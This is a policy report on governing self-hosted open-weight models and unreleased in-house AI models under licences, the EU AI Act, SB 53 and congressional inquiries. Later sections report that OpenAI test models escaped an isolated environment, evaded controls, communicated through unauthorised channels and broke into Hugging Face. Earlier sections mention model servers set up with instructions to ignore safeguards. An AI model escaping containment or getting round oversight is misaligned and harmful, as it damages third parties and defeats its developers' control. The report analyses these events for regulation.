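Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a standard "safety card" that records which models and synthetic data shaped a model, how its developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it behaved in realistic misuse tests. Many existing cards contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", so a company that builds on the model can't learn from the card which tests were run. Chae and colleagues also want to standardise use policies and attach them to a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, so that the policy and the licence no longer conflict.

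A better card would be most useful to companies that want to act responsibly, particularly because the AI Act exempts the developers of many open-source models from providing documentation to businesses that build on those models. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may describe their own models too favourably, and suggest outside audits as a check. They also concede that developers can rarely detect violations of a use policy, and hope that warnings at download, reputation and action by platforms will make up for this.

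Chae and colleagues' proposal does less to ensure that information about a model is passed on to its derivatives. A thorough card on the original model doesn't help if the derivative's card is a few lines of automatically generated text. They leave this problem to future work, and suggest signed cards and software that copies information about a model's origins to each new version.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

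A licence that stays attached to every copy of a model must still be legally enforceable to bind users. US courts enforce the conditions of open-source software licences because copyright protects the code, so someone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that this probably doesn't work for model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process, not a person, sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes purely functional things such as procedures and methods of operation. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, likewise considers weights functional rather than expressive.

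The best argument for copyright in model weights is that copyright already protects compiled programs, which only a machine can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the source code for a compiled program, while nobody wrote the weights. They call protection unlikely "in most cases", which leaves some room for a court to disagree.

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who accepts Meta's terms to download Llama may be bound by them, but someone else who later downloads a derivative from a pseudonymous uploader has made no agreement with Meta and may never have seen its terms. Meta might have a claim against the uploader, but it would first have to identify them.

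Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce its model's terms, though some had suspended accounts. They suspect that companies are wary of a ruling that such terms are binding, because it could be used against the many AI developers that collected training data from websites whose own terms may forbid it.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a model without its licence text may fall back to ordinary copyright, under which only the owner may copy it. If Henderson and Lemley are right and nobody owns a copyright in the weights, that risk largely disappears and missing permissive licences matter less. The developer would also lose its strongest means of enforcing a restriction.

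Unfair competition law has also protected a model in China. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against the company behind the photo app B612 (National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025)). The dispute concerned a model that turns pictures into comic-style images. The court found no copyright infringement, but it held that using the model's structure and parameters without permission was unfair competition (OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026)). China's Supreme People's Court later listed the ruling among its typical cases, which it publishes to make lower courts' decisions more consistent (China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025)). The ruling helps a developer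 against a rival that copies its model, but much less against a private user who breaks an acceptable-use rule, since that user isn't competing with anyone.

Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether weights can contain copies of the works a model was trained on, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. Those cases concern the rights of authors and photographers in their works and don't settle whether a developer owns the weights.

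Licence terms can still influence companies even when their enforceability is doubtful. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises businesses to read a model's licence before using it and to trace the licensing history of any modified weights. A business with customers and investors has good reason to avoid even a weak lawsuit, but a fraudster doesn't. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly than rely on private licences.

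## Self-hosted use that no outside body sees

No one can act on the misuse of a model until someone notices it. The operator of a hosted model can often notice misuse, because every request passes through its servers. When a company or an individual runs their own copy, no outsider sees the requests. An authority can still make a company hand over its records, but it has to know which company to ask. When an individual runs the model, the authority usually has no suspect and no records to ask for.

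### What the operator of a hosted model learns

A hosted service ties each request to an account, usually with an email address and a means of payment, so the operator can find patterns in its logs that no single request would reveal. Someone who asks for a convincing email from a bank's fraud department may be preparing a training exercise for the bank's staff, but an account that asks for 4,000 versions in six languages probably isn't. The operator depends on complaints to learn what happened afterwards. If a victim forwards a fraudulent message, the operator can search for the request that produced it.

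The leading operators employ security and fraud teams to do this. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, notes that these operators have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their models for spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusions.

Several legal duties also depend on knowing how a model is used, including incident reporting under the AI Act and California's SB 53, and the Act's duty to keep assessing systemic risks after release. These duties apply to developers of large enough open-weight models, but a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. It may learn of one from the press or the police, without proof that its own model was involved. Official incident counts will therefore tend to make hosted models look more dangerous than private copies, regardless of the actual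 incident rates.

Operators of hosted models also miss misuse. Some agree not to store business customers' requests, and a careful criminal can spread the work over many accounts.

### When the user is also the operator

When a company runs its own copy of a model, no outside party sees the use as it happens. The company usually keeps some records, because it needs them to fix faults and control costs. Its employees may also notice misuse, and its auditors may ask about it. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents, but those rules start only in December 2027 and don't cover ordinary uses such as summarising customer calls.

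A private individual may have a chat history on their computer, but they can delete it. The platform that supplied the weights may have a record of the download, and a cloud company may know that the person rented computing power, but neither record includes what the person asked the model. Because the Act excludes personal use, most such people have no deployer's duties. Outsiders normally learn of the use only if it causes damage that someone investigates, as happened after the breaches of several South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

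### The House committees' investigation

Two US House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spent seven months examining how American companies use open-weight models from China. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added DoorDash to the inquiry.

The committees requested documents from all three companies, questioned them in briefings and reviewed their written answers and internal model evaluations, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. Their 50-page report, published on 20 November, treats the companies as case studies.

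Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers rented from American providers. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but a model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. The House committees also cover Anysphere's Composer 2, whose Chinese base model an outside developer had identified in March.

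The committees conclude from this that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone can download the weights without becoming the developer's customer. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so even a complete list of Alibaba's paying customers would not have included them.

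The committees' main evidence of how widely Chinese models are used is their 41% share of downloads over a year on the leading platform for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model every day, while Airbnb could serve all its customers from one download. Better figures exist for hosted services. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Chinese models took the top three places in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that counts the text its customers process. OpenRouter can count it because the requests pass through its systems, but no outside body can count the use of private copies this way.

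The investigation also shows that "hard to track" use can still be tracked. DoorDash evidently had records that let it count the Chinese model families it used and estimate how long it would take to replace them. Outsiders could not see those records until Congress asked. But such requests are slow. Two committees took seven months to examine three companies, and an outside developer had already exposed one of them.

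### How the chairmen argue their case

The report, by the committees' two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argues for a policy. They released it under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They had stated much of their conclusion on the day they opened the inquiry. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they accused the two companies of decisions that "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

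The facts about the companies are more reliable than the conclusions because most of those facts come from the companies' own answers. Airbnb has confirmed that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, though it told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". In the first 20 pages or so, which Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

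In their foreword, the chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which spread through rural America because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They are right that models are harder to trace than equipment, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. The security risk is less similar, because people feared that Huawei could reach into its equipment from abroad, whereas weights on an American server don't send anything back to Alibaba. The chairmen worry more about how the models behave, and cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

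Price and quality explain much of the use. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen also warn that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. These agreements could increase companies' dependence but would also leave a record of who uses the model.

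Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the committees propose ways to make AI use more visible. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" among the report's 12 recommendations. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and software companies already use them to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. With such a list, a company buying Cursor could have learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

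According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also want to bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models, with few exceptions, and to extend the ban to high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Officials could hardly enforce the ban without knowing which models contractors use. But a bill of materials can be wrong if the supplier is misinformed or dishonest, and suppliers often receive derivative models with poor documentation. It also lists which model a company runs, but not what the company does with it.

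### Counting self-hosted servers

Security researchers can find some private copies by scanning the internet for computers that respond like model servers. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. SentinelLABS worked with the scanning company Censys, which had already published its own count in *Ollama Drama* (2025). *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched for 15 programs, including Ollama. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted servers that anyone could use without logging in. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives a figure from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

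| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services using any of 15 programs | 320,102 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Ollama services among them | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Computers running Ollama | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Computers running Ollama, seen at least once | 175,108 |
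| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers open without a login | 12,269 |
| Elzer and colleagues | September 2026 | Ollama servers listed on Shodan | Nearly 20,000 |

Much of the variation comes from the length of the scan. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the computers it found, about 63,000, only once in 293 days. Some of these may be the same machine under a new address, since home internet addresses often change. About 23,000 computers, close to the number Censys found in a single day, produced roughly three quarters of all sightings. *Ollama in the Wild*, a study that Elzer and colleagues cite, likewise found 152,137 addresses over 362 days.

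Honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers, also inflate the counts. Censys found that more than half of the Ollama computers it detected were on Amazon's network, and that over 70% of those ran 49 or more services each, which a real user would rarely do. Excluding computers with more than 45 services cut Censys's total by half. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study, traced 88,257 of the 320,102 services to Amazon, so honeypots may have inflated that total too. It also includes about 29,000 installations of Jupyter Notebook and FastAPI, general programming tools that may not be running a language model.

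The scans miss far more installations than they wrongly include. According to SentinelLABS, Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan can find it only if someone has changed that setting. Scans also can't find a company's server behind a firewall. Some check only the port (a numbered network channel) that Ollama normally uses, but Censys found over a quarter of installations on other ports. The scans therefore mostly find installations whose owners were careless or wanted remote access, while someone planning a crime has good reason to keep the default setting.

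The models the scans find are also mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the versions SentinelLABS identified used strong 4-bit compression. The scans therefore provide little evidence about who runs the largest open-weight models, which need data-centre hardware.

Even when a server is exposed, a scan shows more about how it is set up than how it is used. SentinelLABS could list the installed models and found that nearly half the computers offered models that can operate other software. At least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls that count a minimum, and it wouldn't include models whose refusals someone had removed from the weights. SentinelLABS also couldn't classify the network type for 16% to 19% of the computers, which it describes as anonymous. But knowing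 that a computer is on a home network doesn't identify its owner either. An investigator would need the internet provider's records to do that.

The owner of an exposed server may not know how others use it. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated searches for open servers, but some visitors tried to install models that do not refuse requests or to extract earlier users' conversations. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use exposed servers to produce spam and phishing messages at the owner's expense. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but the decoys had no real model behind them, so a criminal who wanted working output would soon have left.

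### Models that employees download

A company may know no more than an outsider about which models its own staff run. Many companies list approved AI tools and enforce the list with software that blocks certain websites or looks for confidential data leaving the network. These measures work reasonably well against an employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot. But if the employee downloads a model and uses that instead, the network carries one large file transfer, and the contract never leaves the laptop. Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* warns that locally run models bypass a company's data-loss prevention and monitoring.

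Independent surveys show that unapproved AI use is common, but they mostly concern hosted chatbots. A study from MIT's Project NANDA found that workers used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). In a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to Thomson Reuters. Neither figure measures how many employees run downloaded models.

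The evidence on downloaded models comes from companies that sell monitoring products. Computer Weekly reported that in 2025 the security company Netskope described platforms such as Ollama and LM Studio as the fastest-growing category of unsanctioned AI. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish how common the practice is, because a category can grow fastest if it started very small. Netskope also gains customers if employers worry about unsanctioned AI.

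An employer can look for these models by checking staff computers for the programs that run them. This can show that someone has installed Ollama, but not whether they use it to tidy up their own notes or to screen job applicants, a difference that matters legally. Under the AI Act, a company is a deployer if it uses a system under its authority, and it is unclear whether that covers a model an employee runs without permission. The personal-use exclusion doesn't fit, because the employee is using the model for work.

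Among unapproved tools, a downloaded model can be better for confidentiality than a personal chatbot account, which sends data to the chatbot's provider. Running a model locally doesn't in itself send data anywhere, though Splunk lists data theft "through local model inference" among the risks. A strict ban on downloaded models could push some employees towards personal chatbot accounts instead.

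### The proposal to make companies disclose Chinese models

In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people, that the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the idea. AsiaOne's version of the report describes it as a "name and shame" campaign that would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

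Large companies could probably comply at modest cost, as DoorDash's answers to Congress suggest. The administration would have more trouble deciding what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. To investigate its break-in, Hugging Face used a Chinese model that Nvidia had compressed. Whether these models count as Chinese depends on the test, and the reports don't include one. A rule might cover every model derived from a Chinese one, or only services that a Chinese company operates. It might also follow the EU's criterion, so that a model would no longer count as Chinese once someone had added more than a third of the original training computation.

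| Model in use | Chinese ancestor | Ancestor, with a one-third limit | Chinese operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, through Moonshot's own service | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| GLM-5.2, compressed by Nvidia | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Airbnb's fine-tuned Qwen | Counts | Probably counts | Doesn't count |
| Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen | Counts | Depends on how much training it added | Doesn't count |
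| A new American model trained on Kimi's answers | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The operator test would miss nearly all the use that worries the chairmen. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure idea and told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure, which suggests a test based on a model's ancestry. An ancestry test is the easiest to state, but it would give the same label to an untouched copy and to a model that an American company had spent months retraining. Companies would also need to know a model's ancestry, and often their only source is a page that a previous uploader filled in. Applying the one-third limit would require training figures that many developers don't publish.

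Outsiders could check some disclosures by testing the product. Composer 2's base model became known because anyone could use Composer 2 and examine its behaviour. Nobody outside Airbnb can run such tests on the model that summarises its support calls, so a false or missing notice about an internal tool might go undetected unless an employee spoke up.

The rule would do little to meet the visibility condition. Customers would learn that Airbnb uses Qwen, which Airbnb already admits, but not whether anyone misuses the model. The rule would not cover private individuals or companies using American open-weight models. It might still help if researchers found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, because officials would know which companies to warn.

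### Privacy as a reason to self-host

People choose self-hosted models for many of the same qualities that make them hard to govern. Elzer and colleagues name privacy, control and lower costs as the main motives. A lawyer may have a duty not to show a client's documents to outsiders, and a journalist may be protecting a source. Hugging Face kept its attacker's data and stolen credentials on its own systems for a similar reason.

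Data-protection law can also favour self-hosting. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model normally needs a data-processing contract with the operator. It also needs extra safeguards if the records go to a country whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers needs neither, though it still needs a lawful reason to use the records. If an authority required each such hospital to send it a copy of every request, it would recreate the exposure the hospital was trying to avoid.

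Self-hosting protects privacy only if the operator sets it up well. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger who finds an exposed model with access to company documents could ask it to summarise the project roadmap. Hosted services generally have specialists to prevent such mistakes, but a small firm with one overworked administrator may not. Such a firm might protect its clients better with a hosted service and a good contract.

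A company can keep its own logs and hand over the relevant part when a regulator or court has grounds to ask, as it does with its accounts. This gives investigators evidence after an incident, but no warning beforehand. Police can search an individual's home computer with a warrant, but they need a suspect first. To detect misuse any earlier, authorities would have to routinely monitor what people do on their own machines. The bill of materials and the disclosure plan would record which model a company runs, but not what anyone asks it.

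## Models their developers use but never release

Unlike a private copy of an open-weight model, a model that its developer never releases has weights held by a known company, which can switch the model off at any time. But outsiders can't see how the company uses it, and many legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. A company that never releases a model may therefore have few legal duties for it, however capable it is.

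In-house use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that companies often run versions with fewer safeguards internally, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other models, which they would rarely allow a customer's chatbot to do. In-house models are often more advanced, too. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

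### How outsiders learned of the July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how long outsiders can take to find out about an in-house model. An OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that models in testing were reaching the open internet from an environment meant to isolate them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The public learned of these warnings on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report.

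Hugging Face announced the intrusion in mid-July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. It did not identify the more capable model as the internal-only prototype until a week later, in an update to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). The intrusion also affected two other technology companies, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

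It is less clear when European officials found out. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI also told the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told the office only after publishing the post, or if the office did not pass the information on.

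OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. They published 91 pages of analysis on 26 August, alongside 37 pages from OpenAI. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether the company could have prevented the break-in.

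In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to the prototype, which it describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar incidents at Google and Anthropic, including Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

### When in-house use counts as a release in the EU

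The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which combine a model with the software, tools and permissions needed to do a job. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that places a system on the market or puts one into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks and report incidents therefore apply to an unreleased model only if a company can place it on the market without giving it to anyone outside.

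Recital 97 partly answers this. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the binding articles. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. There is an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the European Commission follows the recital and treats internal use as placing on the market if the process is essential to such a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union.

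For a model that a laboratory uses only for research, the argument that the Act applies has five steps:

1. The laboratory connects the model to tools and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. Staff use the system in the EU, so the laboratory has put it into service there.
3. Under recital 97, the laboratory has therefore placed the model on the market.
4. The research is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights, so the exception for internal processes does not apply.
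5. None of the Act's exclusions for research applies.

### The case for covering research models

Andrš raised this question about OpenAI's prototype in September 2026 and argued that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. She considers the question especially important for AI that builds new versions of itself, because a company may do that work entirely internally.

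Pistillo thinks companies usually connect in-house models to tools because the models would be much less useful without them. He also reads the EU AI Act to mean that an American company can put a system into service in the EU by giving its European staff access. Even if the system runs only in California, the Act can apply when European colleagues use its output.

A company's research may be essential to its products if its in-house model writes much of the code for the next commercial model and runs many of the experiments. On this view, the more a company relies on AI for its research, the more likely it is to owe duties for the in-house model.

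The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering building and testing a model, but not later using the finished model for other work. Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts such research with "product-oriented" research, which gets no permanent exclusion.

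The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions, normally on a small scale, while product-oriented research aims to develop products or improve production. By this test, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw is scientific, but finding ways to use a company's chips more efficiently is product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that the test has limits, since pure science can be done on a large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and basic research can end up in a company's next product.

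He also argues that excluding in-house general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act could then cover a company's simpler internal systems but not its most capable ones.

### The case against

Companies can make a good argument from the wording of Article 2 that models they only use themselves are not covered. The EU's legislators included "putting into service" for systems but not for models. Pistillo accepts that if "placing on the market" covered a company's own use, the two terms would differ little. The argument for coverage therefore relies mainly on recital 97, which also contains the exception for internal processes. According to the recital, model duties should "in any case" not apply to such processes, which suggests that the exception takes priority.

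Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that this permanently excludes a research prototype it never releases. Recital 97 could not bring the prototype back under the Act, because recitals are not binding and EU courts do not let them override articles. The word "before" seems to imply that a release will follow, but the text sets no deadline for one.

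Most research models are probably not essential to a product either. OpenAI deactivated its prototype in July and went on selling its products. "Scientific research" could also have a wider meaning than Pistillo gives it. In the EU's data-protection law, the term has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded research.

The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally does not apply to a model a company uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights. The table shows how the text applies to some typical uses.

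| In-house use | Likely position under the Act's rules for models |
|---|---|
| Answering customers in a commercial service | Covered, because the service depends on it |
| Screening the company's job applicants in the EU | Probably covered, because it affects people's rights |
| Writing code for the company's products | Unclear, depending on the meaning of "essential" |
| Designing the next commercial model | Unclear, for the same reason and because of the research exclusions |
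| Testing a model before anyone uses it for other work | Probably not covered |
| Studying a model built only for scientific experiments | Not covered |

If a laboratory uses a model only for research, the argument against coverage fits the text better. The argument for coverage is much stronger when the model also does everyday work for the company's products, as many in-house models do. No court has ruled on the question.

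OpenAI's prototype is a difficult case because it broke into Hugging Face during a test of its abilities, and the Act generally excludes testing before release. The Act does cover trials in real-world conditions, but this means planned trials outside the laboratory, not a laboratory test that gets out of control. If the prototype reached personal data, it may also have affected people's rights, which could bring it under the Act. But the duties would then begin only after the accident they were supposed to prevent.

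### What regulators receive about in-house models

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable. A likely reason for the difference is that the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If an incident involved only a model that its developer never released, the duty to report would depend on the same disputed reading of "placing on the market".

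Even if the Act covers an in-house model, the AI Office may learn little about it. Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the office a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper find that the office mainly receives reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The office would not routinely receive information about what the model could do.

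The office can demand more information, but it has to know what to ask for. Users, outside researchers and journalists often point out problems with released models, but they have no access to models that stay in-house. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need facts about a model to show that the law applies, but can demand those facts only if the law applies. Employees can sometimes help, and 高 notes that the Commission has opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report suspected violations.

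### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly, so there is no need to argue that it counts as a release. Its main duties on internal use fall on large frontier developers. Kwon and Casper set out the provisions:

- The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10)).
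- The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)).
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (section 22757.12(d)). The default is every three months, but the statute lets the developer set another reasonable schedule.
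- Reports of critical safety incidents must mention whether internal use was involved (section 22757.13(a)(4)).

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. But it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that never releases a model does not have to publish a report on it.

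The law does not define "extensively", so a company has considerable freedom to decide when a research tool becomes a model in extensive use. The state also receives only summaries, not the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for checking that the summaries are accurate. A company might therefore understate a risk without the state noticing.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the four categories in the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models communicated through unauthorised channels and got around controls. But the deception must occur outside a test designed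 to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about both conditions.

New York's RAISE Act will impose duties on internal use very similar to those in SB 53. It will also require large frontier developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew their registration every two years. The state will then know which companies to question, but not which models they run. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

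### When a company decides not to release a model

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

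The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point, since the prototype harmed outsiders even though OpenAI never meant to release it. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from customers who would misuse it, and nobody can download the weights unless they leak or someone steals them. But the duties tied to release may then never begin. California would not require the company to publish a report on the model, and in the EU the company could argue that the Act does not cover it. The voluntary US federal review might not reach the model either, because its 30-day period counts back from a release to trusted partners.

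Legislators wrote most AI rules on the assumption that the greatest risks begin when customers get access. A company can therefore face less public scrutiny for a model it considers too dangerous to sell than for one it considers safe enough, even if it has no intention of avoiding the rules.

### Military, defence and national security uses

Even the broadest reading of the AI Act leaves out some in-house models. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. Recital 24 justifies it mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating the use of force.

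The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends a surveillance system to a civilian rescue service, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one system to both soldiers and hospitals must also comply. The exclusion covers an intelligence service's work for national security but not ordinary police work.

Article 2(3) refers to systems, not general-purpose models, so a company that offers a model to the public appears to keep its duties for that model even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a company builds solely for a defence ministry, because the Act also preserves the member states' authority over national security.

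A defence ministry can also download an open-weight model and run it on an isolated network. The original developer would still have any duties that came with the release, but the Act would place none on the ministry for purely military use. Secrecy would keep most outsiders from seeing what the ministry did with the model. National law, parliamentary oversight and the laws of war would still apply, but they depend on institutions other than the AI Office.

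### Inspecting and stopping an unreleased model

An authority that knows about an in-house model can do much more about it than about published weights, because inspectors can go to the company for the model, its test results and often detailed records of its use. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models even before release. If the developer has no plans to release a model, the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers it. Regulators in other industries can go as far as keeping inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators do this at power plants.

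An order to stop using the model can also work. OpenAI shut down its prototype voluntarily, and a regulator with the necessary powers could have ordered it to. If OpenAI had published the prototype's weights, Hugging Face could still have studied the attack, but it might never have learned which model was responsible, because a stranger running a private copy would have little reason to come forward.

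Legislators could close much of the legal gap for in-house models by making duties begin when a company trains or starts using a sufficiently capable model, rather than when it releases the model. They could also require companies to tell regulators that such a model exists. For an open-weight model, starting duties earlier would help regulators only while the developer had the only copy.

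## Who answers when a privately run model does harm

When someone uses a private copy of a model to steal money, nobody is likely to own up as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. The police or the victim must work out what happened from whatever traces remain. They may prove that a model was involved and still have nobody to sue or prosecute.

### Four steps from a harm to a responsible party

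Tracing a harm to someone who can answer for it takes up to four steps:

1. Involvement: show that an AI model helped to cause the harm.
2. Version: identify the model, including any modifications.
3. Operator: identify the person or organisation that ran it.
4. Fault or defect: show that someone acted wrongly, or that the model or a product built on it was defective.

The number of these steps a case needs depends on the defendant. To convict a fraudster, a prosecutor has to identify them and prove intent, but doesn't have to show which model wrote the messages. A victim who sues the model's developer has to identify the model and show a fault or defect, but could in principle win without learning who ran it.

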